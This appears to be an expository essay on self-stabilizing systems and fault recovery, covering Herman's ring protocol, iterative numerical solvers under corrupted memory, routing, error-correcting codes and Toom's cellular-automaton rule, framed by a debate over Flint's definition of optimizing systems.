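Recovery with probability 1 doesn't require the rule to favour the target, either. Suppose the ten-bit register goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, wrapping at the ends, and stops if it reaches 0. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but from 512 this takes 262,144 steps on average, whereas halving takes ten. If Flint's "tendency" means "probability 1", this register counts as an optimizing system, unless it must also arrive reasonably quickly.

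Devismes and colleagues conclude that weakly stabilizing programs are easier to design and that the theorem makes them useful wherever the schedule is random. If all the machines move together, each can toss a coin before each move and move only on heads. When the two machines elect a leader this way, exactly one of them moves in a given round with probability 1/2, so they need two rounds on average.

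In other programs, it helps if machines move together. Devismes and colleagues give one in which two machines must both change from 0 to 1. When both hold 0, either may change, but a machine that holds 1 while the other holds 0 must change back to 0. They can therefore reach the target only by changing at the same time. The coin tosses still work there, because sometimes both machines toss heads and move together.

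### Herman's ring

In 1990, Ted Herman, who compiled the bibliography, published an algorithm for a ring of identical machines that recovers with probability 1. The ring has an odd number of machines, n, and each holds one bit. In every round, all the machines simultaneously compare their bits with their left neighbours' bits. A machine whose bit matches has a token and flips its bit with probability 1/2, and the other machines keep theirs.

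Flipping the bit passes the token to the right. If a machine keeps its token and receives another in the same round, its bit then differs from its neighbour's, so both tokens disappear. Going once round the ring, the bit changes an even number of times, because it must end at its starting value. With an odd number of machines, an odd number of bits therefore match their neighbour's. Each match is a token, so the number of tokens is always odd and the last one can't disappear. With four machines, the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 would leave no token, and no bit would ever change again.

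Every machine acts in every round, so no daemon can interfere. Identical machines in identical situations no longer have to do the same thing, which removes the obstacle that forced Dijkstra to make one machine different from the others.

How long recovery takes was an open problem for 25 years. Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015), in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, describe the history. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan had found that if there are three tokens, with gaps a, b and c between them, the average number of rounds until one is left is exactly

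4abc/n

One can check the formula by tracking the product abc through one round. Each token either stays or moves on one place, so the gaps change by p, q and r, each of which averages 0. Any two gaps share a token, which lengthens one and shortens the other if it moves, so pq, qr and rp each average −1/4. The product pqr is always 0, because at least two of the three tokens do the same thing and the gap between them stays the same. The average of (a + p)(b + q)(c + r) is therefore abc − (a + b + c)/4, which is abc − n/4 because the gaps add up to n. So 4abc/n falls by exactly 1 per round on average, and it is 0 when two tokens meet.

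The product of three gaps with a fixed sum is largest when the gaps are equal, which gives 4n²/27 rounds. For nine machines with three tokens three places apart, that is 12 rounds. The case of three machines that all hold the same bit can be checked directly. After one round, all three bits are equal again with probability 1/4, and otherwise one token is left, so the average is 4/3 rounds, which matches the formula.

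McIver and Morgan conjectured that no starting arrangement, with any number of tokens, takes longer than three equally spaced tokens. More tokens require more collisions, but they also start closer together. For nine machines, successive proofs lowered the upper bound from 162 rounds in 2004 to about 76 in 2005 and 12.6 in 2014. Bruna and colleagues then proved the conjecture, and *Generalized solution for the Herman Protocol Conjecture* (2015) gave an independent proof.

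The difficulty was finding a quantity that starts low enough and still falls by at least 1 per round on average. The natural extension of 4abc/n to more tokens adds up products of three gaps. If all nine machines have tokens at the start, it equals 13.3, above the limit of 12, but at first it falls by 4 per round, much faster than necessary. Bruna and colleagues subtracted a sum of products of five gaps. The new quantity falls more slowly, but still by at least 1 per round, and for nine tokens it starts at about 9.8.

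The recovery time depends on how often the machines pass their tokens. For any passing probability r, *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) gives n²/(27r(1 − r)) rounds for three equally spaced tokens among n machines. With nine machines, this is the same 12 rounds at r = 1/2, but about 33 at r = 0.9. If every machine always passed its token, the tokens would go round in step and never meet.

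These are all average times, and convergence is never certain by any fixed deadline. In the ring of three machines, the chance that more than one token remains after k rounds is (1/4)^k, which is about one in a million after ten rounds but never 0. Recent guarantees for networks of identical machines are still probabilistic. For n machines, the leader-election algorithm in *Informative Trains* (2026) converges within a stated number of rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

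### Weaker forms of closure

Weak and probabilistic stabilization relax convergence but keep closure unchanged. Pseudo-stabilization does not require a safe state, only that every run behaves correctly from some point on.

Suppose a register holds 0 or 1 and its value should stay constant. At each step, the daemon may change a 0 to 1 or leave it alone, but a 1 never changes. Every run is eventually correct, since the value changes at most once. But a run that stays at 0 forever never reaches a point from which correct behaviour is guaranteed, because the value could still change at the next step. The register is therefore pseudo-stabilizing but not self-stabilizing. Flint's definition can't express this guarantee, because the only set of states that every run must reach and stay in is the whole space. The lecture notes define self-stabilization as "every run has a correct ending", so this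 register would satisfy their definition but not Tixeuil's.

Loose stabilization still requires the system to reach a safe state, but the system must stay in safe states only for a long time, not forever. Researchers developed it for population protocols, in which large numbers of very simple agents interact in pairs. *A Space-Time Trade-off for Fast Self-Stabilizing Leader Election in Population Protocols* (2025) describes a loosely stabilizing protocol by Yuichi Sudo and others that has an adjustable parameter τ. From any starting state, n agents elect a single leader in expected time on the order of log n and keep it for expected time on the order of n to the power τ. With a thousand agents and τ = 3, ignoring constant factors, they elect a leader in about ten units of time and keep it for about a billion. The number of states per agent grows only like τ log n, whereas a fully self-stabilizing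 protocol that the paper describes as economical needs n.

Flint concedes that one may have to consider a system's behaviour only up to some time T. Loose stabilization is similar, but makes T part of the guarantee. A loosely stabilizing protocol can also be a component of a fully self-stabilizing one. The protocol in *Complementary Time-Space Tradeoff for Self-Stabilizing Leader Election* (2025) runs a loosely stabilizing protocol to provide a temporary leader for several of its other parts. This is enough because the designer can choose τ so that, with high probability, the leader lasts longer than those parts need.

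## Which iterative numerical methods recover from corrupted memory?

A numerical method that converges from any first guess may not recover from a fault. At the start of a run, the user chooses the guess and the program sets everything else it stores to match. A fault partway through can change any stored value, including values the program never recalculates. Flint's square-root program, for example, reaches a root from a first guess of 3, but not if a fault sets its step size to 0 early in the run.

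A method that converges from any first guess is guaranteed to recover from corrupted memory if its next state depends only on the current estimate and on data that faults can't change. A corrupted estimate then acts as a new first guess, and on the next pass the program recalculates any other corrupted values.

### Contractions

Take a program that stores two numbers and updates them together by the rule

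x ← y/2 + 1, y ← x/2 + 1

The state (2, 2) is a fixed point. Suppose a fault changes the state to (100, −50), so that x is 98 too high and y is 52 too low. The next state is (−24, 51), where x is 26 too low and y is 49 too high. Each variable's new error is half of the other's old error, so the larger error halves in every round. After 17 rounds, the larger error is about 0.0007.

This rule is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant c below 1. Here c is 1/2, and the distance is the difference in x or the difference in y, whichever is larger. A contraction can't have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Since each step at least halves the distance to (2, 2) from any starting state, the basin is the whole plane.

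The errors in this run never reach exactly 0, so the legitimate states must form a small region, such as every state with both numbers within 0.001 of 2. The rule never takes a state out of that region, which gives closure, and it brings any starting state into the region in finitely many rounds.

This rule is the Jacobi method for solving linear equations, applied to x − y/2 = 1 and y − x/2 = 1. The method solves each equation for its own variable, using the current values of the others. It is a contraction if, in every equation, the coefficient of that equation's own variable is larger in absolute value than the absolute values of the other coefficients added together. Boston, Gong and Carbin (2018), in *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models*, note that the number of extra iterations Jacobi needs after an error grows at most logarithmically with the error's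 size. Even from an error of 10³⁰⁸, close to the largest number Python can store, the two-variable rule gets within 0.001 of the solution in 1,034 rounds.

On a real computer, the guarantee fails if a fault turns x into "not a number" or infinity, because the next y gets the same value, the next x gets it from y, and so on forever. The program needs a check that replaces such values. If the check also replaces any number outside the range where the answer must lie, it limits the recovery time. With a range of −1,000 to 1,000, recovery takes at most 20 rounds.

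*Self-stabilizing Numerical Iterative Computation* (Bickson, Hoch and colleagues, 2009) turns the Jacobi method into a self-stabilizing algorithm for sensors that correct one another's readings. In each round, a sensor adds its own reading, multiplied by a weight, to a weighted sum of its neighbours' latest outputs. It stores only the result and keeps no count of rounds. Under a condition like the one above, the outputs approach the correct solution from any starting state, even if the readings keep changing. If the readings stay within δ of some fixed values, the outputs end up within a constant times δ of the solution for those values. For the two-variable rule the constant is 2, so if the added 1s vary by up to 0.1, x and y end up within 0.2 of their targets.

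Bickson and colleagues simulated networks of 100 sensors. Each round was guaranteed to reduce the error by about a third when the sensors formed a ring, but by only 3% when they were scattered at random. Reducing the error by a factor of a thousand could therefore take up to 17 rounds in the ring and 227 in the scattered network.

They treat the weights as "part of the code", which faults can't change. In the two-variable rule, if a fault changes the 1 in the first update to 5, the rule converges just as reliably, but to (7.33, 4.67). If a fault changes the 1/2 in the same update to 4, the errors grow without limit from almost every state. Such faults aren't rare, because the fixed data often takes up more memory than the estimate. In a solver that stores five coefficients for each unknown, a random bit flip is about five times as likely to hit a coefficient as the estimate.

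### Updating in any order

If separate processors hold x and y, each works at its own speed and may use an outdated value from the other. According to *On Parallel or Distributed Asynchronous Iterations with Unbounded Delays* (2022), Chazan and Miranker were among the pioneers of these asynchronous iterations, and Baudet introduced a general model that allows delays of any length. Chazan and Miranker's work dates from 1969, five years before Dijkstra's paper.

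Asynchronous iteration is more demanding than Dijkstra's daemon in one respect, because an update may use outdated values, whereas Dijkstra's machines always read their neighbours' current values. But the convergence theorems for asynchronous iteration assume that every old value eventually goes out of use. They also assume a fair schedule, in which every component keeps being updated, and Dijkstra's ring does not need one.

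The two-variable rule still recovers. Suppose that after the fault no copy of x or y, including any copy in transit, is more than 98 away from 2. Each processor then writes a value within 49 of 2, whichever copy it reads. Once the processors no longer use the older copies, they write values within 24.5 of 2, and the bound keeps halving. If both processors update in every round and never use a value more than three rounds old, each halving takes at most four rounds, so full recovery takes at most 68 rounds. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) proves rates of this kind for contractions in general.

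Not every rule that converges in step also converges out of step. Consider

x ← 0.6x + 0.6y, y ← 0.6y − 0.6x

When x and y are updated together, each round multiplies their distance from (0, 0) by about 0.85. But suppose x's processor runs alone until x settles at 1.5y, and then y's processor runs alone until y settles at −1.5x. From y = 1, x goes to 1.5, y to −2.25, x to about −3.4, and so on without limit, even though both processors keep getting turns and neither uses an old value. In Dijkstra's relaxation example, by contrast, updating in step caused the trouble.

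Chazan and Miranker proved that a linear rule converges on every such schedule if and only if it still converges when each coefficient is replaced by its absolute value (described in *Asynchronous parareal time discretization for partial differential equations*, 2021). The rule above fails this test because, with absolute values, it takes (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.2) and then to (1.44, 1.44).

In 1983, Dimitri Bertsekas gave a more general condition that also covers nonlinear rules. It requires a series of nested regions that close in on the target, and the rule must take every state in one region into the next. Each region must also be a box, with a separate range for each variable, because a processor may combine an old x with a new y. If both values come from states inside a box, the combination is inside it too. Discs lack this property, since (2.9, 2) and (2, 2.9) are both within 1 of (2, 2),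 but (2.9, 2.9) is not. The 0.6 rule shrinks every disc around (0, 0), but it moves (1, 1), a corner of a square centered there, outside the square.

### Shortest paths in a network

Many results on asynchronous iteration assume continuous variables. *Dynamic Asynchronous Iterations* (2020) points out that this rules out problems with discrete states, such as routing, and credits Üresin and Dubois with one of the first conditions that cover such problems. Their condition, from the late 1980s, also uses nested boxes.

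Routing is studied as both an optimization problem and an example of self-stabilization. Suppose each machine in a network stores its distance to a destination D. D always reports 0. Every other machine adds each neighbour's stored distance to the length of the link to that neighbour, then stores the smallest total. This calculation finds the shortest path from every machine, so it is an optimization algorithm in the ordinary sense. It also corrects the stored distances after a fault, without any machine reading all of them.

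Suppose three machines, D, A and B, are connected in a line, with a link of length 100 between D and A and one of length 1 between A and B. The correct distances to D are 100 for A and 101 for B. If a fault sets both stored distances to a million, A changes its value to 100 in the first round, and B changes its value to 101 in the second.

If the fault sets both distances to 0, recovery takes 101 rounds. A compares the real route, of length 100, with an apparent route through B of length 0 + 1, and stores 1. B also stores 1, because A's old distance was 0. In the next round both store 2, then 3, and so on. Each machine's wrong distance is calculated from the other's, so each round the distances rise only by the length of the link between A and B. If the link between D and A had length one million, this three-machine network would need a million and one rounds.

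The rule isn't a contraction, because during the slow recovery the errors fall by 1 per round, however large they are, instead of by a fixed proportion. It still converges, as a comparison of two extreme runs shows, one starting with every distance at 0 and the other with every distance infinite. Raising a neighbour's distance never lowers the distance that a machine calculates, so a run from any non-negative distances stays between these two. Distances only rise in the run from 0 and only fall in the run from infinity, so the two runs bound nested boxes, which shrink to the correct distances, as Bertsekas's condition requires. The machines therefore recover whatever order they update in.

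The argument requires links of positive length. If the link between A and B has length 0 and a fault sets both machines' distances to 0, the distances stay at 0 forever, because each machine finds a route of length 0 through the other.

A change in the network can have the same effect as a fault. If the link between D and A shortens from 100 to 1, the stored distances are too large, and the machines correct them in two rounds. If it lengthens from 1 to 100, the distances are too small and the correction takes 100 rounds. If the link breaks, the correct distance is infinite and the machines count upwards forever. RIP, an early Internet routing protocol, stops the count by treating 16 as infinite. With links of length 1, A and B would reach 16 after 15 rounds. The limit also means that RIP cannot use routes longer than 15.

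Value iteration, a method for planning decisions, stores a value for each situation and repeatedly sets it to the best available reward plus the expected value of the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. Because of the discount, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so values that are too low recover within the same bound as values that are too high. In *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure*, Coleman and Sosonkina (2026) ran value iteration across several processors and delayed one of them by 100 milliseconds. The run finished 7.7 times as fast when the other processors continued with old values as when they waited, although the processors did more work in total. The speed-up was 2.9 times for the Jacobi method and 16.9 times for a calculation from quantum chemistry.

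### Why does the conjugate gradient method fail?

The conjugate gradient method solves the linear equations Ax = b, where A is a symmetric matrix and the dot product v·Av is positive for every nonzero vector v. Solving the equations is equivalent to minimizing ½x·Ax − b·x. In exact arithmetic, the method finds the solution from any first guess in at most as many steps as there are unknowns.

Besides the estimate x, the method stores a residual r, which should equal b − Ax and points straight downhill, and a search direction p. Initially p equals r. Each step does the following:

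1. Calculate the step length α = (r·r)/(p·Ap).
2. Add αp to x, and subtract αAp from r.
3. Divide the new r·r by the old one to get β, and replace p with r + βp.

The program never recalculates r from x, because that would take another multiplication by A, usually the slowest part of a step. For the equations x − y/2 = 1 and y − x/2 = 1, it reaches (2, 2) from (1, 0) in two steps. The table shows what happens if the earlier fault occurs between those two steps.

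| Stage | Estimate | Stored residual | True residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| After step 1 | (1, 1.5) | (0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| After the fault | (100, −50) | (0.75, 0) | (−124, 101) |
| After step 2 | (101, −49.5) | (0, 0) | (−124.75, 101) |

Step 2 changes the estimate by (1, 0.5), as it would have without the fault, and the program stops with the answer (101, −49.5) and a stored residual of exactly zero. The step leaves the difference between the true and stored residuals at (−124.75, 101), and further steps would too, because adding αp to x subtracts from the true residual exactly what the program subtracts from r.

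A corrupted direction does different damage. Suppose the fault leaves the estimate alone after step 1 but changes the direction p to (0, 1), at right angles to the residual r = (0.75, 0). The residual points downhill, so a step at right angles to it can only raise the objective. After that step, the new residual's dot product with p is −r·r, using the old r. Multiplying by β turns this into minus the new r·r, which cancels the new r·r in the next direction's dot product with its residual. Every later direction is therefore also at right angles to its residual. The objective's height above its minimum goes from 0.375 to 0.53, 0.89 and 1.36, and keeps rising. Although the method converges from any first guess, it fails from many values of the full state, which includes r and p.

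A method can store extra values and still recover from corrupted memory. Gradient descent with momentum also uses the previous estimate. One such rule, whose target is 0, replaces x with 0.75x − 0.25 × (previous x). If x is 1 and a fault sets the previous value to 1,000, the next x is about −249. But the effect of the fault roughly halves with each step, and after 20 steps x is within 0.001 of 0.

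### Sao and Vuduc's periodic correction

Sao and Vuduc (2013), in *Self-stabilizing iterative solvers*, apply Dijkstra's idea of self-stabilization to the conjugate gradient method and to steepest descent, a simpler method that always moves along the residual. They call a state valid if it meets a condition the solver needs to converge. They add a mechanism that takes the solver from any invalid state to a valid one within a fixed number of iterations. The mechanism runs whether or not a fault has occurred, so the program needs little fault detection beyond a check for infinities and "not a number" values.

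For conjugate gradient, the mechanism periodically restores the relations between the estimate, the residual and the direction. In the example, a correction just after the fault would recalculate the residual as (−124, 101). It would then move along the stored direction, (0.75, 0.375), to the lowest point on that line, (2, −99), and choose a new direction, (0, 126.25), so that the next step doesn't undo the progress already made. One ordinary step then gives (2, 2).

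The proof relies on the Zoutendijk condition, which applies to methods that choose suitable step lengths. Under this condition, the squared size of the gradient times cos²θ has a finite sum over all steps, where θ is the angle between the search direction and the downhill direction. If θ stays well away from 90° at the corrected steps, the gradient at those steps must shrink to 0. Sao and Vuduc can therefore prove convergence even while faults continue, provided the corrections are frequent enough, whereas Dijkstra's guarantee applies only once faults have stopped. Without faults, the modified solver matches ordinary conjugate gradient apart from rounding.

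Their experiments measured convergence and overhead for several types and rates of faults, with a small part of the computation guaranteed to be correct. They also analysed how much reliable computation the method needs for a given fault rate and problem. *How to Make the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method Resilient* (2019) notes that this need for reliable computation is the main restriction. A correction that used a corrupted A or b would restore consistency with the wrong equations. The correction schedule also needs protection. If the program counts down to the next correction, a fault that sets the counter to a billion postpones that correction for a billion steps.

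*Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) describes the approach as reliable restarting. A full restart recalculates r from x and sets p equal to r. This makes the current estimate a new first guess, so a method that converges from any first guess will recover. But restarting discards the directions that make the method fast, and restarting after every step would turn it into steepest descent. In *Fault-tolerant numerical iterative algorithms at scale* (2025), Tremodeux, Agullo and colleagues similarly warn that recalculating the residual at regular intervals could affect the convergence rate unpredictably.

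### Solvers since 2013

Most later work on conjugate gradient detects errors and then corrects them or restores a saved state. *Algorithmic Self-Repair* (Markarian and Panthakkan, 2026) classes such redundancy separately from self-stabilization. *TwinCG* (2016), which uses duplicate threads, lists Sao and Vuduc's method among "unreliable fault tolerance mechanisms" and does not consider it further.

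Checksums can find and repair an error without a second copy of the calculation. Suppose multiplying a vector by the matrix A should give (3, 5, 2), but a fault makes it (3, 9, 2). The program can use sums prepared in advance to work out that the entries should add up to 10, or to 19 when multiplied by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The actual totals, 14 and 27, are too high by 4 and 8. Since 8/4 is 2, the error is in the second entry, and subtracting 4 repairs it. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) uses this technique, with a tolerance for rounding, and adds a third checksum, which also makes it possible to detect two errors at once. Schöll, Braun and colleagues (2015) reported that error detection in their conjugate gradient solver added an overhead of between 0.04% and 1.70%.

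A checkpoint, or saved state, helps only if the program saved it before the corruption, because an error that is still undetected at the time of the save goes into the checkpoint too. Tremodeux and colleagues therefore combine three kinds of protection. The program checks for arithmetic errors after every few iterations. Less often, it checks its memory with checksums and saves its vectors in memory. Less often still, it saves everything, including the matrix, to permanent storage. The researchers calculate the intervals between these steps that minimize the expected time per iteration.

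If crashes are the only failures, a standard formula gives the best interval between saves as √(2μC), where μ is the average time between failures and C is the time a save takes. With one failure a day and five-minute saves, that is two hours. The results come from a mathematical model, not from runs on a large machine, and the model assumes that the checks catch every error and that no silent errors occur during them.

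A theorem about a solver's recovery applies only if the hardware fails in the ways the theorem assumes. Boston and colleagues built a system called Leto to check programs against specific kinds of faults. The programmer describes the possible faults, such as at most one wrong multiplication per run, and Leto checks whether the program still meets the conditions for recovery. They used it on the Jacobi method and on the self-stabilizing versions of conjugate gradient and steepest descent.

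Research on corrupted data continues for both families. *The Detection and Correction of Silent Errors in Pipelined Krylov Subspace Methods* (2024) covers relatives of conjugate gradient that communicate and compute at the same time. Fox's *Reliable Decentralized Solvers in Unreliable Computing Environments* lists work from 2022 on asynchronous Jacobi methods designed to withstand both corrupted and delayed data.

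Coleman and Sosonkina (2026) tested only delays, but they found that stored history can make a method more fragile. They added Anderson acceleration, which stores a window of recent estimates and combines them to converge faster. In value iteration and the chemistry calculation, it still helped when processors used old values. In the Jacobi method, late results overwrote parts of the accelerated estimate, and the acceleration failed at every window size and frequency they tried. Plain asynchronous Jacobi, which keeps no history, tolerated the same delays.

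## Does "despite perturbations" add anything to convergence?

In her review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system still tends to the target, by the definition of a basin. If the perturbation moves the system out of the basin, the definition doesn't guarantee that it will reach the target. She concluded that Flint had simply defined an attractor, which in dynamical systems theory is a set of states that a system tends towards.

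The argument holds for any rule that determines the next state from the present one alone. After the halving register is overwritten with 900, it behaves exactly like a register that started at 900. Self-stabilization theory relies on the same fact. Tixeuil separates transient faults, which stop at some point, from intermittent ones, which can occur at any time. The proof for Dijkstra's ring contains no faults. It covers every starting state, including the one left by the last transient fault, so the number and kind of earlier faults make no difference.

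But the argument leaves out how long the system takes to return and how far it strays on the way. The definition of an attractor that Kosoy quoted requires that states close to the attractor stay close to it when something disturbs them slightly, which convergence alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose a register holds a number from 0 to 1023. It adds 1 at each step, goes from 1023 to 0, and then stays at 0. Like the halving register, it reaches 0 from all 1,024 states. If someone adds 1 to each register every 1,500 steps, the halving register is back at 0 after one step. The counting register has to count up to 1023 before it returns to 0, which takes 1,023 steps, so it spends only about a third of its time at 0.

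### Faults that arrive faster than recovery

When the estimate is far above the root, each step of Newton's method for √2 roughly halves it. If someone overwrites the estimate with a million, the method needs 23 steps to get within 10⁻⁹ of √2. If this happens every ten steps, the estimate never gets below about 977. A million is in the basin of √2, so Kosoy's argument covers each overwrite individually, but the method never produces a useful answer when the overwrites come this often.

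Her conclusion holds if "tends towards" means only that the system moves towards the target when undisturbed. One reader of Flint's essay noticed that his wording allows this, because he requires a system to tend towards its target, not to reach it. But someone who wants the square root of two needs the method to reach that value, and whether it does depends on the recovery time and the interval between faults, neither of which appears in the definition.

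If recovery takes at most R steps and each step has an independent chance p of a fault, the chance at any moment that the last R steps had no faults is (1 − p)^R. The system is in its target at least that often. For the halving register, R is 10. With one fault per hundred steps on average, the register is at 0 at least 90% of the time. With one per ten steps, the guarantee drops to 35%.

Large systems do worse under perturbations because they recover more slowly and have more parts that can fail. Suppose each machine in Dijkstra's ring has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault during each move. A ring of ten machines needs at most 124 moves to recover, during which about 0.001 faults are expected. A ring of a hundred machines can need 14,749 moves, during which about 1.5 faults are expected. The proof of self-stabilization covers both rings, but it is a much weaker guide to how the larger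 one will behave in practice.

A system can also appear to have recovered before it has. Tixeuil describes algorithms that repair their visible output quickly when only a few machines are corrupt, but take much longer to repair their internal variables. If a second fault strikes before the internal variables are repaired, the remaining and new corruption together may exceed the number of faults the algorithm can repair quickly.

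Small pushes can add up in the same way. Suppose Flint's gradient-descent loop runs without its stopping test and is resting at √2. After a single push of −1.4, the estimate is still positive, so it climbs back to √2. But if someone subtracts 0.005 after every pass, the estimate drifts down, because between 0 and √2 the loop corrects it by at most about 0.0044 per pass. It crosses 0 after roughly a thousand passes and ends near −1.66. If the pushes then stop, it settles at −√2. The push that took the estimate out of its original basin was no bigger than the others, and it did so only because the earlier ones had already brought the estimate close to 0.

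### A memory that settles on the wrong data

A computer's memory faces faults for as long as it is switched on. One way to protect it is the Hamming (7,4) code, named after Richard Hamming, which stores four bits of data in seven. Number the positions 1 to 7. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the other three positions hold check bits, chosen so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

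- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The data 1011 are stored as 0110011. If a fault flips position 5, the word becomes 0110111, and the first and third parity groups now have an odd number of 1s. The first positions in those groups are 1 and 4, and their sum, 5, is the position of the error. The memory then flips that bit back. Each single-bit error makes a different combination of groups fail, so the sum always locates it.

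There are 128 seven-bit words, and 16 of them are codewords, meaning they pass all three checks. Each codeword and the seven words that differ from it in one bit form a ball of eight words. The 16 balls don't overlap, so together they contain all 16 × 8 = 128 words. Every word is therefore at most one correction away from a codeword.

Suppose two bits of 0110011 flip, in positions 5 and 6, giving 0110101. The first two groups fail, and 1 + 2 is 3, so the memory flips position 3, which was correct. The result, 0100101, holds the data 0101, with three of the four bits wrong, but it passes every check, so the memory can no longer detect the errors.

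If the memory corrects itself at regular intervals and each bit has a 0.001 chance of flipping in each interval, the chance that two or more of the seven bits flip in the same interval is about 0.00002. Over 10,000 intervals, the chance of this happening at least once is about 19%. Without any correction, the four data bits would be practically random by then. Correcting ten times as often over the same period cuts the 19% to about 2%, because a second flip has less time to occur before the first is corrected.

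How Kosoy's argument applies depends on the target. If the target is the set of all 16 codewords, the basin is all 128 words, so no number of flips can take the memory out of it. The memory is then self-stabilizing, but it loses its data when it settles on a different codeword from the one stored. If the target is the stored codeword, the basin has only eight words, and two flips are enough to leave it. No memory can be self-stabilizing with respect to its data, because self-stabilization requires the same outcome from every state, including the states that represent other data. A memory must have several basins, and its reliability depends on how rarely noise carries it from one to another.

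### Toom's rule

Bigger codes tolerate more flips, but something has to read the whole word and correct it. Gács (2018), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, notes that occasionally comparing the results of two whole computers doesn't help either, because both will probably have suffered faults between comparisons. Repair has to happen everywhere, all the time. Cellular automata are a natural setting for this. They are grids of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by the same rule, based on the states of a few nearby cells.

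Suppose a large square grid stores a single bit by copying it into every cell, and each cell repairs errors by taking the majority value among itself and its four neighbours. This rule alone never corrects a 2 × 2 block of wrong cells, because each cell in the block has two wrong neighbours, which together with its own value make three votes out of five. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, explains that noise which flips cells equally often in both directions wears away a wrong square of side n, but takes about n² steps to do so. If the noise even slightly favours the wrong value, a large enough wrong region grows.

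Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among only itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The 2 × 2 block now disappears in three steps. The north-east cell becomes correct first, because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The north-west and south-east cells follow for the same reason, and then the south-west cell does.

The same thing happens to a wrong region of any shape. The region fits inside a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the south-west corner. Each cell on the sloping side has its northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle, so it becomes correct. A cell just west of the triangle has a correct northern neighbour, and a cell just south of it has a correct eastern neighbour, so these cells stay correct and the error doesn't spread. The triangle's sides therefore shrink by one cell at every step, and a 10 ×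 10 square of errors is gone after 19 steps. Because this speed doesn't depend on the region's size, weak noise can slow the shrinking but can't reverse it, even if all the noise pushes towards the wrong value.

Lake and Ro (2025) note in *Squeezing codes* that other researchers had simulated the rule in 1969, before Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that it withstands noise. Toom later found an exact test for whether a rule erases errors. It applies to rules with two states, 0 and 1, that are monotone, meaning that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. Each set of neighbours that can force a cell to 0 by all being 0 forms a shape, such as a line for two cells or a triangle for three. Such a rule erases every finite island of 1s if and only if no point lies in all of its shapes.

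For Toom's rule, the smallest such sets are the three pairs that can be made from the cell itself and its north and east neighbours. These pairs form the sides of a triangle, which have no point in common, so the rule passes the test. For the five-cell majority, any three of the five cells form such a set. Three cells always include either the centre or two opposite neighbours with the centre between them, so the centre lies in every shape and the rule fails the test.

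Toom also proved that, for monotone two-state rules, this test determines what happens under noise. As *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2025) states the theorem, if the rule erases every finite island of errors, a grid that starts with the correct value everywhere stays mostly correct under weak enough noise. If the rule doesn't, even the weakest noise destroys the stored value completely. For these rules, convergence without noise does imply survival under permanent noise. Kosoy's claim holds here in a much stronger form than her argument supports, but the proof is difficult.

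### Where the theorem stops

Lake and Ro report that nearly all the cellular automata known to keep information without noise, including Conway's Game of Life, lose it rapidly at any nonzero noise level.

A rule that erases every finite island can still fail under noise. In 1978 Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin defined such a rule for a single row of cells. A cell holding 0 takes the majority value among itself and its first and third neighbours to the left, and a cell holding 1 does the same to the right. The rule isn't monotone, because a cell's state determines which neighbours are counted. It erases finite islands of both kinds, but Kihong Park showed in 1996 that strongly biased noise destroys what the row has stored. Toom found monotone rules with three states that also erase all finite islands in a row and fail under noise. These cases answer the redundancy objection most directly,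 because the system converges from every finite pattern of errors and still loses its target under arbitrarily weak noise.

Toom's theorem also assumes that, for any finite set of k updates, the chance that all of them go wrong is at most ε^k, for some small ε. The faults may favour one value and needn't be fully independent. But the condition excludes a power surge that has a one-in-a-million chance of scrambling a thousand neighbouring cells at once, because ε would have to be nearly 1 to allow it.

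In simulations, Toom's rule tolerates far more noise than mathematicians have proved it can. Swart and colleagues proved that it tolerates a fault chance of at least 1 in 12,000 per update, up from about 1 in 10 billion in their earlier analysis. Their simulations put the true limit near 1 in 19 (0.053), over 600 times the proven value.

The grid must also be infinite. On a finite grid, noise always has some chance of flipping exactly the cells that turn one stored value into the other, so every finite noisy automaton eventually loses its stored value. A larger grid can delay this if the rule would keep the value forever on an infinite grid. Gács shows that otherwise, enlarging the grid soon stops helping.

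*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives an explicit error bound for a design that protects a whole computation, not just one bit. The design, by Gács and John Reif, starts with a row of cells that carries out the computation and replaces each cell with a plane of copies. At every step, each plane applies Toom's rule to repair its copies, then the cells compute along the row as before. If the fault probability ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ and the planes are infinite, the chance that any given cell is wrong at any given time is at most 96ε. For finite planes, the bound has an extra term that grows in proportion to the running time but, for small enough ε, shrinks exponentially as the planes get wider. The width of the planes therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of the computation's size.

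However, nobody could build this design at unlimited size. Every cell keeps correcting errors, each correction gives off heat, and the inner cells of a solid block have no separate route for the heat to escape.

Finally, the theorem assumes that all the cells update at the same moment. Chakraborty and Lee write in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (2026) that a rule that is stable with a common clock may not be stable when cells update at independent random times. Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule remains stable without a common clock. Lake and Ro found a rule that provably keeps its bit under weak noise when there is a common clock, but without one quickly turns almost any starting pattern into disorder, even with no noise.

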